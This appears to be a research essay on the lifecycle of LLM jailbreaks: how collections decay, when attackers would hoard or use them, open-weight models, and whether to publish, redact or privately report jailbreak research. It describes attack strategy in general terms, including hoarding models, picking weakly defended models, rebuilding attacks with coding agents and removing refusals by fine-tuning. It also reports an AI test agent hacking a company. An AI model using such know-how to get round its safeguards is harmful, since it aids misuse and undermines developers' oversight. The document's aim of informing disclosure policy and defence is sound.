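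An unsorted collection gets harder to search because attacks that no longer work pile up. If a library's readers pin every trick that has ever worked on its chatbot to a notice board, and nobody takes down the old ones, a reader who picks notes at random will waste more time each year. But if the notes have dates, the reader can start with the newest. Even just after an update that blocks 70% of the tricks, before anyone has posted a new one, about three of the latest ten should still work, so the reader would need about three tries, however old the board is.

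Automated testing makes the clutter less of a problem. With the eight-request screen that Timm and colleagues describe, doubling the collection from 100 methods to 200 adds only about 50 queries at the 70% rate.

In the model, each method fails independently of the others. An update with a 70% chance of blocking each method would then have less than a 1% chance of blocking all 14 working ones. In practice, one good filter can block many related methods at once. For Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, which withstood the leaderboard test, the number of working static universal jailbreaks may be close to zero.

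Both *n* and *d* also depend on what counts as a method. ICLR Blogposts' *Do not write jailbreak papers* points out that a small change can often revive a patched attack, because the patch doesn't fix the underlying weakness. Both values are large if every wording counts as a method and small if only distinct techniques do. Three new techniques per release with 20% blocked would give a stock of 15, almost the same as the 14 wordings in the table, but the techniques would be far more useful because an attacker can write many wordings for each technique.

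### Is it worth saving a jailbreak for a better model?

Some jailbreaks may never reach a public collection because their owners are saving them. A July 2026 essay, *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, points out that a jailbreak becomes more valuable as models become more capable, as long as it still works. If attackers are holding back their best methods, tests based on known attacks will make current safeguards look stronger than they are.

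The essay models the choice with two numbers. One is the jailbreak's half-life, *h*, and the other is *τ*, the time that models take to double in capability. Using the jailbreak today is worth one unit, and each doubling adds another unit. If a jailbreak would earn a criminal $100 today, it would earn $200 after one doubling and $300 after two. The expected value of waiting Δ months is the chance that the jailbreak still works, which halves every *h* months, multiplied by what it would then be worth:

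$$U(\Delta) = 2^{-\Delta/h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)$$

Waiting a little longer raises the value of a working jailbreak but also gives it more time to fail. The best moment to use it is when the two effects cancel out:

$$\frac{1}{\tau} = \frac{\ln 2}{h}\left(1+\frac{\Delta}{\tau}\right)\quad\text{so}\quad \Delta^{*} = \frac{h}{\ln 2}-\tau$$

The term *h*/ln 2 is the jailbreak's average lifetime, so the best delay is the average lifetime minus one doubling time. If the result is negative, the attacker should use the jailbreak at once. The essay takes its doubling time of 4.3 months from METR, a research organisation that tracks the length of tasks AI models can complete.

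| Half-life | Best delay | Chance it still works by then | Expected value (immediate use = 1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 months | Under a day | 99% | 1.0 |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 |

If a jailbreak has a half-life of 12 months, the attacker will probably lose it before using it but still does better on average by waiting. With a half-life of three months, the attacker has almost no reason to wait. On the criminal forums that Hughes and colleagues studied, methods for mainstream models usually lasted a week at most, so users had no reason to save them. The essay focuses more on well-funded groups and calls it "reasonably likely" that some are stockpiling jailbreaks, but offers no direct evidence.

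Its assumption that jailbreaks gain value has some support. Zhu and colleagues found that on four of their five benchmarks, jailbreaks reduced accuracy less as models became more capable. An old jailbreak that still works on a new model should therefore give the attacker most of the new model's abilities. But the gain of one unit per doubling is a guess, and the result depends heavily on it. If the value doubled each time instead, an attacker should wait indefinitely when *h* is longer than *τ* and attack immediately when it is shorter. If today's models can already do what the attacker wants, the attacker gains nothing by waiting.

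Jailbreaks also tend to fail suddenly when a developer updates the model or its filters, so their failure rate isn't constant. An attacker who expects an update next week has reason to use a jailbreak this week, whatever its average lifetime.

The model also treats using a jailbreak as a single event. On The Cognitive Revolution, Gleave compares jailbreaks to zero-days, software flaws with no available fix. An attacker can quietly use a zero-day on a few systems, but using it on millions will attract attention and lead to a patch. Someone with a good jailbreak could likewise use it sparingly now and keep it for later.

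Saving a jailbreak makes sense only if it is hard to replace. Few people would save one for Grok 4.5 when finding another costs about $58. Any hoarding is therefore most likely to involve the best-defended models, where a lack of public jailbreaks also looks most reassuring.

### What publication changes

Publishing a jailbreak usually shortens its life, because the developer can then fix it. It also affects people who were keeping the same method secret. Suppose a secret jailbreak would have a half-life of 12 months if only routine updates threatened it, and also 12 months if the only threat was someone else publishing it. The two risks add up:

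$$\frac{1}{h} = \frac{1}{h_{\text{updates}}} + \frac{1}{h_{\text{publication}}}$$

The combined half-life is six months, and an attacker's best delay falls from 13 months to 4.4. Active public research should therefore make attackers use their jailbreaks sooner, on less capable models, but only if developers fix the jailbreaks that researchers publish. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies can usually fix a jailbreak once they know about it, but some published ones have gone unfixed for months.

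Publication also gives the jailbreak to people who didn't have it. Suppose one attacker would have used a secret jailbreak for a year, whereas 100 people would use a public one until the developer fixed it. Publishing it reduces the total time it is in use, added up across attackers, only if the developer fixes it within about four days. If only ten people would use it, the developer would have about five weeks.

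Shevlane and Dafoe (2020), in *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge*, ask more generally how much a publication helps attackers and how much it helps defenders. Attackers gain little if they would have found the method anyway or can't use it. Defenders gain little if they already knew about the problem, if no good fix exists, or if a fix is too expensive to deploy widely.

They argue that publication most helps people in a "Goldilocks zone" of ability, who are skilled enough to use the knowledge but not to discover it. For jailbreaks, this would include someone who can run a program from a code repository but couldn't have written it. An expert red-teamer gains less, and someone who can't follow the instructions gains nothing. Publishing code or easy-to-use tools widens the zone to include less skilled people. Coding agents do the same, because they can turn a paper into working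 code.

A common defence of publishing is that somebody else would soon publish the same thing. Shevlane and Dafoe think researchers should set this argument aside and ask what rule they would want the whole field to follow. The stock model illustrates why, since one more paper hardly changes *n*, the number of public methods, but the habits of the whole field determine it.

Shevlane and Dafoe tentatively conclude that publication improves security less in AI than in software, because AI misuse often exploits social habits that nobody can patch. In one of their examples, criminals committed fraud by using AI to imitate a chief executive's voice on the phone. People can't easily stop recognising one another by voice. A jailbreak of a hosted chatbot is closer to a software flaw, because one company controls the product and can change it for everyone, so publishing a jailbreak should help defenders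 more than publishing a method for faking voices.

### What happened with software flaws

Software researchers have argued about publishing flaws for decades and have better data. *Information Disclosure and the Diffusion of Information Security Attacks* compared flaws made public through full disclosure with those made public through more limited channels. Full disclosure brought the first attack sooner, and attacks spread faster and reached more of the potential targets, but the total volume of attacks didn't change. According to a summary for a course at Temple University, full disclosure shortened a flaw's effective life but made attacks more intense during that time. The effect was larger when many other flaws were coming out, perhaps because defenders were too busy to handle them all.

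The same number of attacks can still do more harm if more of them come before defenders are ready. How quickly a jailbreak is fixed therefore matters more than how many people eventually try it.

Arora, Nandkumar and Telang (2006), in *Does information security attack frequency increase with vulnerability disclosure?*, found that patches can attract attackers. Attacks fell when a software company patched a flaw that was already public, but rose sharply and then gradually declined when it patched one that nobody had published. Attacks probably rose because the patch revealed the flaw before many users had installed the fix. A hosted chatbot largely avoids this problem because its developer can update it for everyone at once.

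Software flaws can stay secret for years. *Zero Days, Thousands of Nights* (Ablon and Bogart, 2017) studied more than 200 zero-day exploits, which are programs that use flaws with no fix yet. The data came from a private group that finds such flaws and covered 2002 to 2016. An exploit lasted 6.9 years on average, but a quarter lasted less than about a year and a half. Outsiders found and disclosed about 5.7% of a stockpile each year. If jailbreaks lasted as long as these exploits, the best wait under the hoarding model would be about six and a half years.

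People have drawn opposite conclusions from these figures. If outsiders rarely find the same flaw, disclosing it protects few people. The low rate may also mean that software has so many flaws that fixing one makes little difference. But even a small chance that an enemy finds the flaw could justify disclosing it if the damage would be severe. Ablon and Bogart also could not count flaws that other private groups had found and kept secret, so the true rate of rediscovery may be higher.

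### Where the comparison fails

A software patch normally removes the flaw completely, but a jailbreak patch may block only some wordings of a technique. Disclosing a jailbreak therefore helps defenders for less time than disclosing a software flaw, unless they use it to train a filter that recognises the whole technique. Such a filter may also block harmless requests, whereas fixing a software flaw rarely takes anything away from legitimate users.

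Jailbreaks are also probably easier to rediscover than zero-days. Nobody seems to have measured how often jailbreaks are rediscovered, but every technique in Barton-Cooper's template was already public. If that is typical, secrecy protects people from a jailbreak for a much shorter time than from a zero-day.

The biggest difference from ordinary software is that the attacker decides whether to install the patch on a downloaded AI model. People running unpatched software are the potential victims, so they have good reason to update it. Someone who misuses a downloaded model wants the unpatched copy and will keep it.

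### Attackers can choose the model

An attacker can choose which model to use, so the average strength of many models' safeguards is a poor measure of the risk. *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard* argues that overall security depends largely on the weakest advanced models that people can access. Suppose five developers each have a 90% chance of having fixed a known jailbreak. If their chances are independent, there is a 41% chance that at least one hasn't fixed it.

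The weakest model also has to be capable enough for the task. A chatbot with no information about the novel can't reveal its ending, however easy it is to trick. But several capable models are poorly protected. The security company F5 ranks 31 models on both capability and security. Its *Capability is closing the open closed gap security is not* places the open-weight model GLM-5.2 fourth in capability but 24th in security, and DeepSeek-V4-Flash sixth and 28th. MiniMax-M3, another open-weight model, ranks ninth in capability and tenth in security, so a capable open-weight model doesn't have to be insecure. F5 sells security products and designed the security index itself, but Barton-Cooper's results for DeepSeek are consistent with F5's.

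Whether hoarding is worthwhile also depends on which other models the attacker can use. *Media Monitor* (2026), summarising an article in MIT Technology Review, says that open-weight models trail closed ones by only a few months. Suppose the gap stays at three months. In the hoarding model, a jailbroken closed model would then always be worth 3 ÷ 4.3 = 0.7 units more than the best open-weight model. If the attacker can use the open-weight model without a jailbreak, the jailbreak adds only those 0.7 units whether it is used now or later, so there is no reason to save it. Hoarding would make sense only for an attacker who needs something that the open-weight models available at the time can't do.

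### Models that nobody can patch

A developer can take down its own copy of an open-weight model and release a safer one, but it can't recall the copies that other people have downloaded. *Beyond the Binary* (2026) notes that people can also get around the model's safeguards with jailbreaks or further training. In the stock model, *d* is zero for a downloaded copy. After ten releases' worth of new methods, all 100 would still work, and the collection would become more useful every year.

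Ablon and Bogart call a software flaw "immortal" if it will stay in a product forever because the maker no longer updates it. Shevlane and Dafoe describe a closer parallel from 2003, when a researcher showed how to work out a building's master key from the key to a single room. The only complete fix was to replace the locks, one building at a time. Publishing the method helped would-be intruders much more than it helped the locks' owners. Those owners still wanted to keep intruders out, unlike someone who has downloaded a model to misuse it.

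But an attacker with a downloaded model may not need a jailbreak, because fine-tuning (training the model a little more on new examples) can remove its refusals. Gleave says this still works but has become harder as models have grown. FAR.AI usually needs at least a few weeks to prepare a new open-weight model for fine-tuning, but at most a few hours to jailbreak one. Fine-tuning also requires a minimum number of GPUs. Public jailbreaks are therefore most useful to people who can run an open-weight model, or rent access to one, but can't retrain it.

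Gleave prefers to protect models by leaving the most dangerous documents out of the training data, because a jailbreak can't extract knowledge that the model never learned. OpenAI did this with GPT-OSS. Someone could still teach the model the missing material, but Gleave expects that to take far more data than removing a refusal, probably hundreds of billions of tokens. This protection works better for biology than for hacking, because it is hard to leave out what a hacker needs without making the model worse at ordinary programming.

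A closed model's safeguards can keep an ability from attackers only until an open-weight model catches up. WNYC's *These AI models are free, private, and will never say 'no'* cites the International AI Safety Report's estimate that open-weight models are less than a year behind. In September 2026, according to *Media Monitor*, Anthropic argued that GLM-5.3 posed a major risk of cyberattacks because anyone could download and modify it. Anthropic has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells closed models that compete with GLM, but it is right that anyone can download and modify the model.

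### The case for defenders

Gleave now thinks that defenders have the advantage, at least when an attacker needs detailed help over many messages, after arguing for most of a decade that attackers had it. In the older research, an attacker only had to make a program mislabel one image, whereas an attacker who wants help with a weapon has to get thousands of words of it from a model while several separate monitors check for signs of trouble. Gleave adds that even a jailbroken model usually writes about the harmful plan in its reasoning, where a monitor can detect it.

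Defenders also benefit from every jailbreak they learn about, because retraining a filter to block it is much cheaper than retraining the main model. In the two models above, this raises *d* and lowers *h*. If *h* falls below about three months, attackers have no reason to save jailbreaks, and the ones they use soon stop working. The public stock of jailbreaks can then grow indefinitely without making the best-defended models easier to break.

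The weaker models' defences could catch up too. FAR.AI says every weakness it found belonged to a known class of attack, and other developers already use defences against all of them. If every major developer adopted those defences, fewer models would be easy to attack. Developers can also give their most capable models to defenders first. WNYC reports that companies using closed models to find and fix software flaws may still have an advantage over attackers using open-weight models.

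### The case for attackers

An attacker needs only one method that works on one capable model, so defenders have to protect every such model against every method. Davies's team had broken every model it tried, and according to the summary of his talk, open-weight models are 15 times easier to break than closed ones. Even the leaderboard's strongest models were tested only against static attacks.

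The work that once limited attackers is also getting easier, because coding agents can now rebuild published attacks and programs can sort through old jailbreak collections. Attackers can also use each new open-weight model to write better jailbreaks for closed models. Panfilov and colleagues found that success depends on the gap in ability between the attacking model and its target. If this holds and open-weight models keep pace with closed ones, closed models won't become safer just by becoming more capable.

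Most importantly, defenders can't undo the release of a capable open-weight model. Developers may improve the safeguards on their newest products, but attackers will keep every older model they have downloaded, and the best model available to them gets better with each release. Strict safeguards can also hold back defenders. After one of OpenAI's test agents hacked the AI company Hugging Face, investigators had to analyse the attack with an open-weight model because the safeguards on closed models blocked their requests.

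The two cases are compatible if the defenders' advantage is temporary. The best-defended models can become harder to break while everything they could do a year ago becomes available elsewhere. Gleave expects safeguards mainly to buy time for other protections. That time is useful only if people act before it runs out, and he says some hospitals take more than a year to update their operating systems.

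## What should researchers publish, redact or restrict?

Researchers can usually publish success rates, scoring methods and the general types of attack they used without saving attackers much work. Working prompts, attack code and records of which attacks work on which models save attackers far more work, so there is a good case for restricting them while capable models remain vulnerable. Researchers differ widely in what they withhold, and some publish material that is more useful to attackers than what they restrict.

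### From least to most useful

The table ranks six kinds of release by how much work they seem to save an attacker, with the least useful first.

| Release | What an attacker gains | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Aggregate results | Knowing which model to try | Saves up to about 75% of queries when choosing among four models |
| Harmful requests | Ready-made questions | Models answered 50% of technical requests and 39% of simple ones |
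| Technique descriptions | Enough detail to rebuild many attacks | Five rebuilt attacks averaged 66.5% without the original code and 86.3% with it |
| Exact prompts | An attack that works at once, until a patch | Average success on GPT-3.5 fell from 67.1% to 10.3% after an update |
| Running code | New prompts after a patch | Fresh prompts succeeded on 80% of requests and old ones on 8% |
| Rankings of what works on which model | The best attack to try first | Choosing the best stored string cut a search by 99%, and a random one by a third |

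Aggregate results mainly help an attacker choose a target. Someone who reads FAR.AI's leaderboard will try Grok 4.5 before Claude Fable 5. Without the leaderboard, they could still find the weak models by sending each candidate attack to all four, which would take about four times as many queries.

A list of harmful requests usually doesn't help attackers much, but the wording can matter. The 50% and 39% in the table come from Shukla and colleagues, who sent both kinds of request without a jailbreak. About half of the technical requests were rewrites of simple ones, so the wording probably explains much of the gap.

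Exact prompts can be more useful to an attacker than code if nobody patches the target, because they work immediately and take no skill to run. Results from Chao and colleagues suggest how much work finished text can save. An attack that began with a hand-written template and a ready-made string succeeded on 90% of requests to Llama 2, using 25 queries on average. GCG, which started without either, used about 256,000 queries and succeeded on 3%. The attacks also differ in other ways, and Chao and colleagues didn't count the queries used to find the template and the string, but someone who downloads both doesn't have to make those queries.

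Rankings are useless to someone who can't get the attacks they list, but they make a public collection more useful and can help an attacker target models that nobody has tested yet. When Shukla and colleagues' program used Gemma 3 4B, a small open-weight model, to learn which attacks to prefer, it succeeded on about 82% of requests to the much larger Gemma 3 27B. It succeeded on about 89% when it learned on the larger model itself.

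Nobody has tested the whole order directly. To do that, researchers would have to give equally skilled people different parts of the same collection, then have them attack one current model with its filters on. The existing figures come from different models and measure different things, so the order of the last three rows is partly a judgement.

### Six decisions

| Who decided | Published | Withheld or restricted |
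|---|---|---|
| Chao and colleagues (JailbreakBench) | Prompts, replies, results and code | None of the collection |
| Shukla and colleagues | Code, examples of 70 jailbreaks, and each one's success rate on each model | Harmful requests |
| Timm and colleagues (FAR.AI) | Results by model and domain, and types of technique | Details of the successful jailbreaks |
| Barton-Cooper | Results for 23 models, and the general techniques | The template and how its parts fit together |
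| He and Li | Attack code and the instructions for rebuilding it | Sensitive details in a worked example |
| Pliny | A claim to have a universal jailbreak | The jailbreak |

Chao and colleagues showed their material to leading AI companies before publishing it. They argued, correctly, that most attack code was already public and attackers could make such prompts anyway, though someone with the code for GCG still has to run the search. They also pointed out that search engines could find most of the information the prompts were meant to extract. This second argument was reasonable for 100 test requests to the models of 2024, but people can reuse a template for other requests and on more capable models. A biologist at SecureBio, a biosecurity organisation, reviewed some of the replies Barton-Cooper got from Gemini and Grok. The instructions were sometimes incomplete or scientifically wrong,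 but the biologist judged that the models had given extensive, usable detail on especially dangerous topics.

Shukla and colleagues restricted the part of their work that probably helps attackers least. They approve each request for the test questions, because they consider the questions highly effective and open to misuse. But their paper reports how well each of the 70 jailbreaks worked on each of 15 models. Choosing jailbreaks well instead of at random raised success far more than technical wording in the questions did, which added about 11 percentage points.

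*Evolving Skill-Structured Attack Memory Enhances LLM Jailbreaking* (2026) describes a program that records which strategies worked. The paper recommends guarding these records as carefully as the prompts themselves. It gives average success rates and search costs but only a redacted outline of the program's memory.

Timm and colleagues gave companies an unredacted report before publication so that the companies could correct errors and improve their defences. Government bodies, AI safety institutes, developers and established security researchers can ask for the unredacted report by stating their name, organisation and intended use. Barton-Cooper offers his unredacted findings on similar terms to safety institutes and affected companies. He worried that naming the most vulnerable models could guide attackers, but he named them because he decided that defenders and the public needed to know.

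Barton-Cooper had planned to release the program that led to his jailbreak. If he had, anyone who noticed the same thing he did could have had a working jailbreak within hours. He now advises researchers to check, before publishing a tool, how few changes would turn it into an attack. A policy that covers only papers about jailbreaks would miss tools like this one.

He and Li released their code while they were still working with developers on countermeasures. In July 2026, Pliny, an online jailbreaker who has previously published working jailbreaks, instead withheld a claimed universal jailbreak, fearing that its release could lead to bans on models. Outsiders can't check the claim without seeing the jailbreak.

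The fear had some basis, because the US government had restricted Claude Fable 5 a month earlier over the narrow jailbreak that Amazon's researchers found. Simon Willison's blog quotes the security specialist Kate Moussouris on how minor it was. The model refused to review code for security flaws, so the researchers asked it to repair the code and then turned its answers into test scripts by hand. The blog Running With Scissors contrasts this with GPT-5.6, which OpenAI released in July even though the UK's AI Security Institute had found universal jailbreaks for hacking in it, often within hours. Someone who publishes a jailbreak therefore can't easily predict whether it will lead to a patch, a ban or no action.

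### What openness achieves

Readers need to see the model's replies to properly check an attack's success rate. Chao and colleagues had three experts label 200 jailbreak attempts, added 100 harmless examples, and compared the labels with the verdicts of six automated judges. A judge that searched for stock refusal phrases agreed with the labels only 56% of the time and counted 64.2% of the failures as successes. The best judge, Llama 3 70B, agreed 90.7% of the time. If researchers publish the replies, anyone can rescore the attack with a better judge.

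Even if researchers publish everything, others may be unable to reproduce their results on a hosted model, because the provider can retire it. Anthropic retired Claude 3.7 Sonnet before Barton-Cooper could test it with reasoning switched on, and nobody outside the company can now repeat his other tests on it.

*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (2026), from an industry group that develops AI benchmarks, suggests a middle course. Researchers could publish the model versions, scoring methods, margins of error, broad types of attack and some cleaned-up examples. Readers could then spot many unfair comparisons, such as those between attacks given different numbers of tries, but they couldn't score the replies again.

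Defenders often need more than this. Peng and colleagues needed one working example of each attack to retrain their filter. Universities and small developers may have only public collections to use.

Publication may also embarrass slow developers into acting. Timm and colleagues hope that the leaderboard will make companies compete on safeguards, which requires publishing only aggregate results. The Reddit jailbreak that Fire and colleagues tested shows that releasing a full method doesn't guarantee a fix. There is little evidence on whether either kind of pressure makes companies fix jailbreaks sooner.

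Researchers often say that their techniques were already public, but they draw different conclusions from this. Chao and colleagues published their prompts. *ADVERSA* (2026), a study of how safeguards hold up over long conversations, withheld its exact prompts because they could help attackers without adding much to the research. But it did not warn the affected companies, on the grounds that it had found no new weakness. Barton-Cooper withheld his template and reported it.

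Researchers have good reason to describe techniques that are already public, but less reason to publish a working combination of them. In FAR.AI's test, the expert's combinations were about 12 times as likely as random ones to be universal jailbreaks on Grok 4.5, although both used the same techniques. So Barton-Cooper was right to treat his template as sensitive even though other people had published all its parts.

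### Does science need another jailbreak?

The benefit of publishing an attack also depends on whether it teaches researchers anything. *Do not write that jailbreak paper*, an April 2025 essay by Rando, argues that most new attacks don't. He compares the field to ImageNet, an image-recognition contest in which researchers competed for slightly higher scores. Many papers take a known weakness, such as role-play, and show that a new variation succeeds a few percentage points more often. Yet researchers still test defences with the original GCG rather than its slightly improved successors.

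Rando would reserve the main conferences for papers that break a supposedly robust defence, find a new kind of weakness or examine a new kind of system. He sees little value in showing yet again that a small change gets around a patch.

In the version on ICLR Blogposts, a site run by a large machine-learning conference, Rando responds to his colleagues' objections. Some said researchers are poor judges of their own work, so reviewers should help decide what matters. He agrees, but thinks his questions can still help people choose better projects. Others said even minor papers train researchers and build a community that may later make a breakthrough. Rando largely accepts this, but would prefer people to gain that experience on more promising problems.

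Colleagues also told Rando that models are becoming harder to break. He credits most of the progress to closed systems with many components, and notes that people have broken every system in some way. But if the components provide the protection, it is useful to know whether a familiar technique still gets past all of them, even if researchers learn little about the model itself.

He and Li's paper is a hard case for Rando's test. The attack combines ideas from earlier work, but it succeeded about 81% of the time on three commercial models, compared with 37.5% for the best older attack they tried. That gain is much more than marginal, which is a good reason to write the paper and tell the developers, but not necessarily to publish the code, because readers can learn that the models are vulnerable without it.

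Rando is worried about wasted effort, not danger. But if he is right that most new attacks add little to science, publishing them has little benefit to justify even a small risk of misuse.

### Does withholding work?

Withholding a jailbreak protects people only until somebody else finds it. Shortly after Barton-Cooper developed his template in September 2025, Pliny posted a jailbreak for GPT-5.2 that used a similar pretext. Barton-Cooper says they worked independently, though both could draw on the same public techniques. Shukla and colleagues cite work by Dabas and colleagues suggesting that many new jailbreaks are minor variants of known ones.

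One coincidence isn't enough to estimate how often people rediscover jailbreaks. To measure that, researchers would need to take a dated collection of secret jailbreaks and count how many appeared in public each year, as Ablon and Bogart did for software flaws.

Without a measured rate, a simple model can at least show what matters. Suppose a researcher reports a jailbreak privately and tells nobody else. If fixes and rediscoveries each happen at a constant rate, the chance that the fix comes first is

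$$P(\text{fix first}) = \frac{h_r}{h_r + h_f}$$

where *h<sub>f</sub>* is the time by which the developer has an even chance of having fixed the jailbreak, and *h<sub>r</sub>* is the equivalent time for someone else to find it. With invented values of two months for the fix and six for rediscovery, the fix comes first 75% of the time. If the developer also needs six months, the chance drops to 50%. For a downloaded model that nobody can patch, it is zero, and secrecy buys an average of about nine months.

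A detailed description of an attack helps others rediscover it sooner. Researchers He and Li gave a coding agent written instructions based on their attack's design and had it build five versions separately, for about $3 each. The table compares the average success rates of those versions with those of five runs of the original, as judged by GPT-4.

| Target | Original attack | Rebuilt versions |
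|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 91.6% | 74.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 79.2% | 71.6% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 68.4% | 74.0% |

The agent ran on Claude Sonnet 4.6, which never refused to help. The rebuilt versions varied more than repeated runs of the original, but an attacker could build several and keep the best. The experiment probably overstates how much an ordinary description helps, because the attack's inventors wrote the instructions for the agent and guided it through the work in stages.

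Redaction can still help if it removes the details that are hardest to work out. The attacks that Fang and colleagues rebuilt suggest redaction works better for complicated attacks than for simple ones. Barton-Cooper's approach fits this evidence, because he names the general techniques but doesn't explain how he combined them.

### What conferences and hosts require

NeurIPS, one of the largest machine-learning conferences, asks authors in a checklist whether they describe safeguards for releasing data or models with a high risk of misuse. It suggests usage rules, restricted access or safety filters, but acknowledges that effective safeguards are difficult and asks only for a good-faith effort.

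Authors can answer "yes" while providing very different levels of protection. *JailBound* (2026) releases code and aggregate results but withholds prompts, attack records and trained models. *AutoRed* (2025) filters out the most sensitive prompts and shares the rest with anyone who accepts a responsible-use policy. *Stealth Apart, Harm Together* (2026), a paper about attacks on AI agents, describes notifying the affected operators, removing harmful content from the public version and forbidding recipients to share the material.

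The question also omits attack code, covering only data and models. *Enhancing Jailbreak Attacks on LLMs via Persona Prompts* answers "not applicable", explaining that it will release only code and takes its data from existing public sets. An author can therefore complete this part of the checklist without considering attack code, one of the most useful things an attacker could receive.

Dataset hosts largely let owners decide whether to restrict access. Hugging Face, where Chao and colleagues keep some of their data, lets owners ask users for contact details or approve each person before a download.

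*MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* recommends a stricter approach, in which researchers don't release everything by default. They would first consider how severe the weakness is, how easily the attack transfers and scales, and whether anyone can patch the affected models. They would also ask whether a release only documents the weakness or makes it substantially easier to exploit, which is a better test than whether the release counts as data, a model or code.

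### Ways to limit access

In a staged release, researchers first give the full details to the developers who can fix the problem, then publish a redacted version, as FAR.AI did. Everyone else can still learn from the redacted version which models are weak. Staged release works best for hosted models, because nobody can patch the copies of an open-weight model that people already have.

Researchers can also give the full version to outsiders they have vetted. An agreement that anyone can accept, like *AutoRed*'s, will do little to stop a determined attacker, but individual approval at least requires the attacker to invent a convincing identity. However, each recipient could leak the material. If, for illustration, each of 100 recipients independently had a 1% chance of leaking it, the chance of at least one leak would be about 63%. Strict vetting reduces that risk but may exclude newcomers,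 who find it harder to show that they are "established" researchers.

Delaying publication is most useful for exact prompts, which tend to stop working sooner than techniques. If a prompt has a half-life of six months, it has a 25% chance of still working after a year. Researchers could retest the prompt before publishing it instead of relying on a fixed delay. A delay doesn't affect whether the prompt works on downloaded copies of a model.

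Restrictions could also expire once the material no longer works, but a patch by one company is not enough reason to lift them. The JailbreakChat prompt AIM failed on every request when Chao and colleagues tested it on GPT-3.5, GPT-4 and Llama 2, but it worked when Chu and colleagues tried it on DeepSeek-V3, a later model from another company.

A safer rule would restrict the material until it no longer works on any capable model that people can still run. That may never happen with downloaded models. In that case, the restriction would have to last until an attacker could get the same help from another freely available model without a jailbreak.

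## Can private reporting replace public release?

Private reporting can replace the release of working jailbreaks for hosted models if developers accept reports, act on them and let researchers publish a summary afterwards. In August 2026, only Anthropic's programme for jailbreaks that get Claude Fable 5 to help with hacking came close to meeting these conditions. For downloaded models, a private report can keep a method secret for a while, but developers can't patch the copies people already have.

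### How software researchers report flaws

In coordinated disclosure, a researcher privately tells a software company about a flaw, gives it a limited time, usually a few months, to write a fix, and then publishes. During the wait, the researcher can still warn other companies that have the same flaw. A coordinator often helps when many companies are involved. The best-known coordinator, CERT/CC, is part of the Software Engineering Institute and has taken reports since 1988. It contacts the affected companies, helps them arrange fixes and publishes an advisory afterwards. Barton-Cooper and Gleave point out that no single company can then suppress a finding indefinitely.

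This system suits flaws that anyone can reproduce, but a jailbreak may work only some of the time. If it works on 10% of tries, a company that tries it ten times has a 35% chance of seeing no success and may then close the report. Checking a fix takes even more tries. By the rule of three, the company needs about 300 failures in a row to be confident that the success rate is below 1%. Longpre and Appel, in *General-Purpose AI Needs Coordinated Flaw Reporting*, therefore recommend that reports state how often the harmful output appears.

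Jailbreaks also transfer between companies' models, so publication has to wait for the slowest company. If *n* companies each take *m* months on average, and each is equally likely to finish at any time, then

$$\text{average wait for the last fix} = m\left(1+\frac{1}{2}+\dots+\frac{1}{n}\right)$$

If five companies take an average of two months each to fix a privately reported attack, the last fix arrives after about 4.6 months. A researcher who published after the first fix would expose the other four companies.

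Even then, the fix may be incomplete. Resilient Cyber's *Do We Need a CVSS for AI Jailbreaks?* (2026) describes a proof by Apostol Vassilev, a scientist at the US standards agency NIST, that no finite set of guardrails can stop every adversarial prompt. Companies can still make the remaining prompts hard to find, but a researcher who publishes a prompt after a fix may be giving attackers a good starting point for a variant.

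### Where researchers could send a jailbreak

Barton-Cooper and Gleave reviewed the main developers' reporting routes in August 2026. The first two rows of the table cover chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Developer | Route for jailbreaks | Terms |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Weapons bounty | Accepted applicants only; confidentiality covers prompts, replies, findings and messages |
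| Anthropic | Weapons bounty | Accepted applicants only; no disclosure without consent, even after a fix |
| Anthropic | Fable 5 hacking programme | Open to anyone, unpaid, no confidentiality agreement; publication after agreeing the timing |
| Google DeepMind | Feedback buttons and a legal form | No promise of action |
| SpaceXAI, formerly xAI | Email address | Outside the bounty programme |
| Meta | No dedicated route | Jailbreaks excluded from vulnerability reporting |

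Confidentiality terms are useful because a leaked jailbreak could do serious harm before the company fixes it. But the weapons bounties also bar researchers from describing their findings later without permission, and the terms don't clearly let them warn other companies about a jailbreak that works on their models too.

Anthropic treats ordinary software flaws quite differently. In its disclosure policy on HackerOne, a platform for reporting flaws, it asks researchers to wait for written notice before publishing but supports their right to publish. It also leaves them free to report similar flaws to other companies. The Fable 5 programme's approach is much the same, so Anthropic evidently considers it workable for at least some jailbreaks. Biology may need stricter rules because the model's replies can themselves be dangerous. That is a reason to withhold the prompts and replies, but not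 the fact that a jailbreak existed.

The companies also decide how serious each submission is, mostly using criteria that researchers can't see. They have a reason to understate the severity of findings, because they like to advertise how well their models withstood outside testing. Gleave's organisation, FAR.AI, tests models for several developers and has contacts at others. Barton-Cooper and Gleave write that companies still dispute the severity of its findings, set their own timetables and don't guarantee a fix.

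Google says it doesn't run a disclosure programme for jailbreaks because fixing them "requires long-term, cross-disciplinary efforts". Barton-Cooper and Gleave reply that rapid response can use a few examples to block a whole class of jailbreaks. Google may be right about making the model itself resistant, which takes much longer than updating a filter. But a slow fix is a poor reason to refuse reports, since software companies accept reports of flaws that take a long time to repair.

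When Barton-Cooper and Gleave tried Google's feedback button, they could label a reply as unsafe but couldn't describe the jailbreak, and they got no acknowledgement. The legal form asked why the content was unlawful in the user's country.

In October 2025, Barton-Cooper emailed xAI about a universal jailbreak, with screenshots including redacted evidence of chemical weapon instructions. He received only an automated reply. Grok 4 resisted his template much better in his later tests, so xAI may have acted on his report. But without an answer, a researcher can't tell whether the company has fixed the problem or when it would be safe to publish. Some other developers fixed the weakness after he reported it.

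Fear of lawsuits may discourage companies from replying to reports. Barton-Cooper and Gleave cite legal scholars who warned that a written record of a risk could later help someone prove negligence. They also mention that OpenAI supported, and later stopped supporting, a bill to limit developers' liability for mass harm. Both points make the motive plausible, but neither is evidence that fear of lawsuits caused any company to ignore a report.

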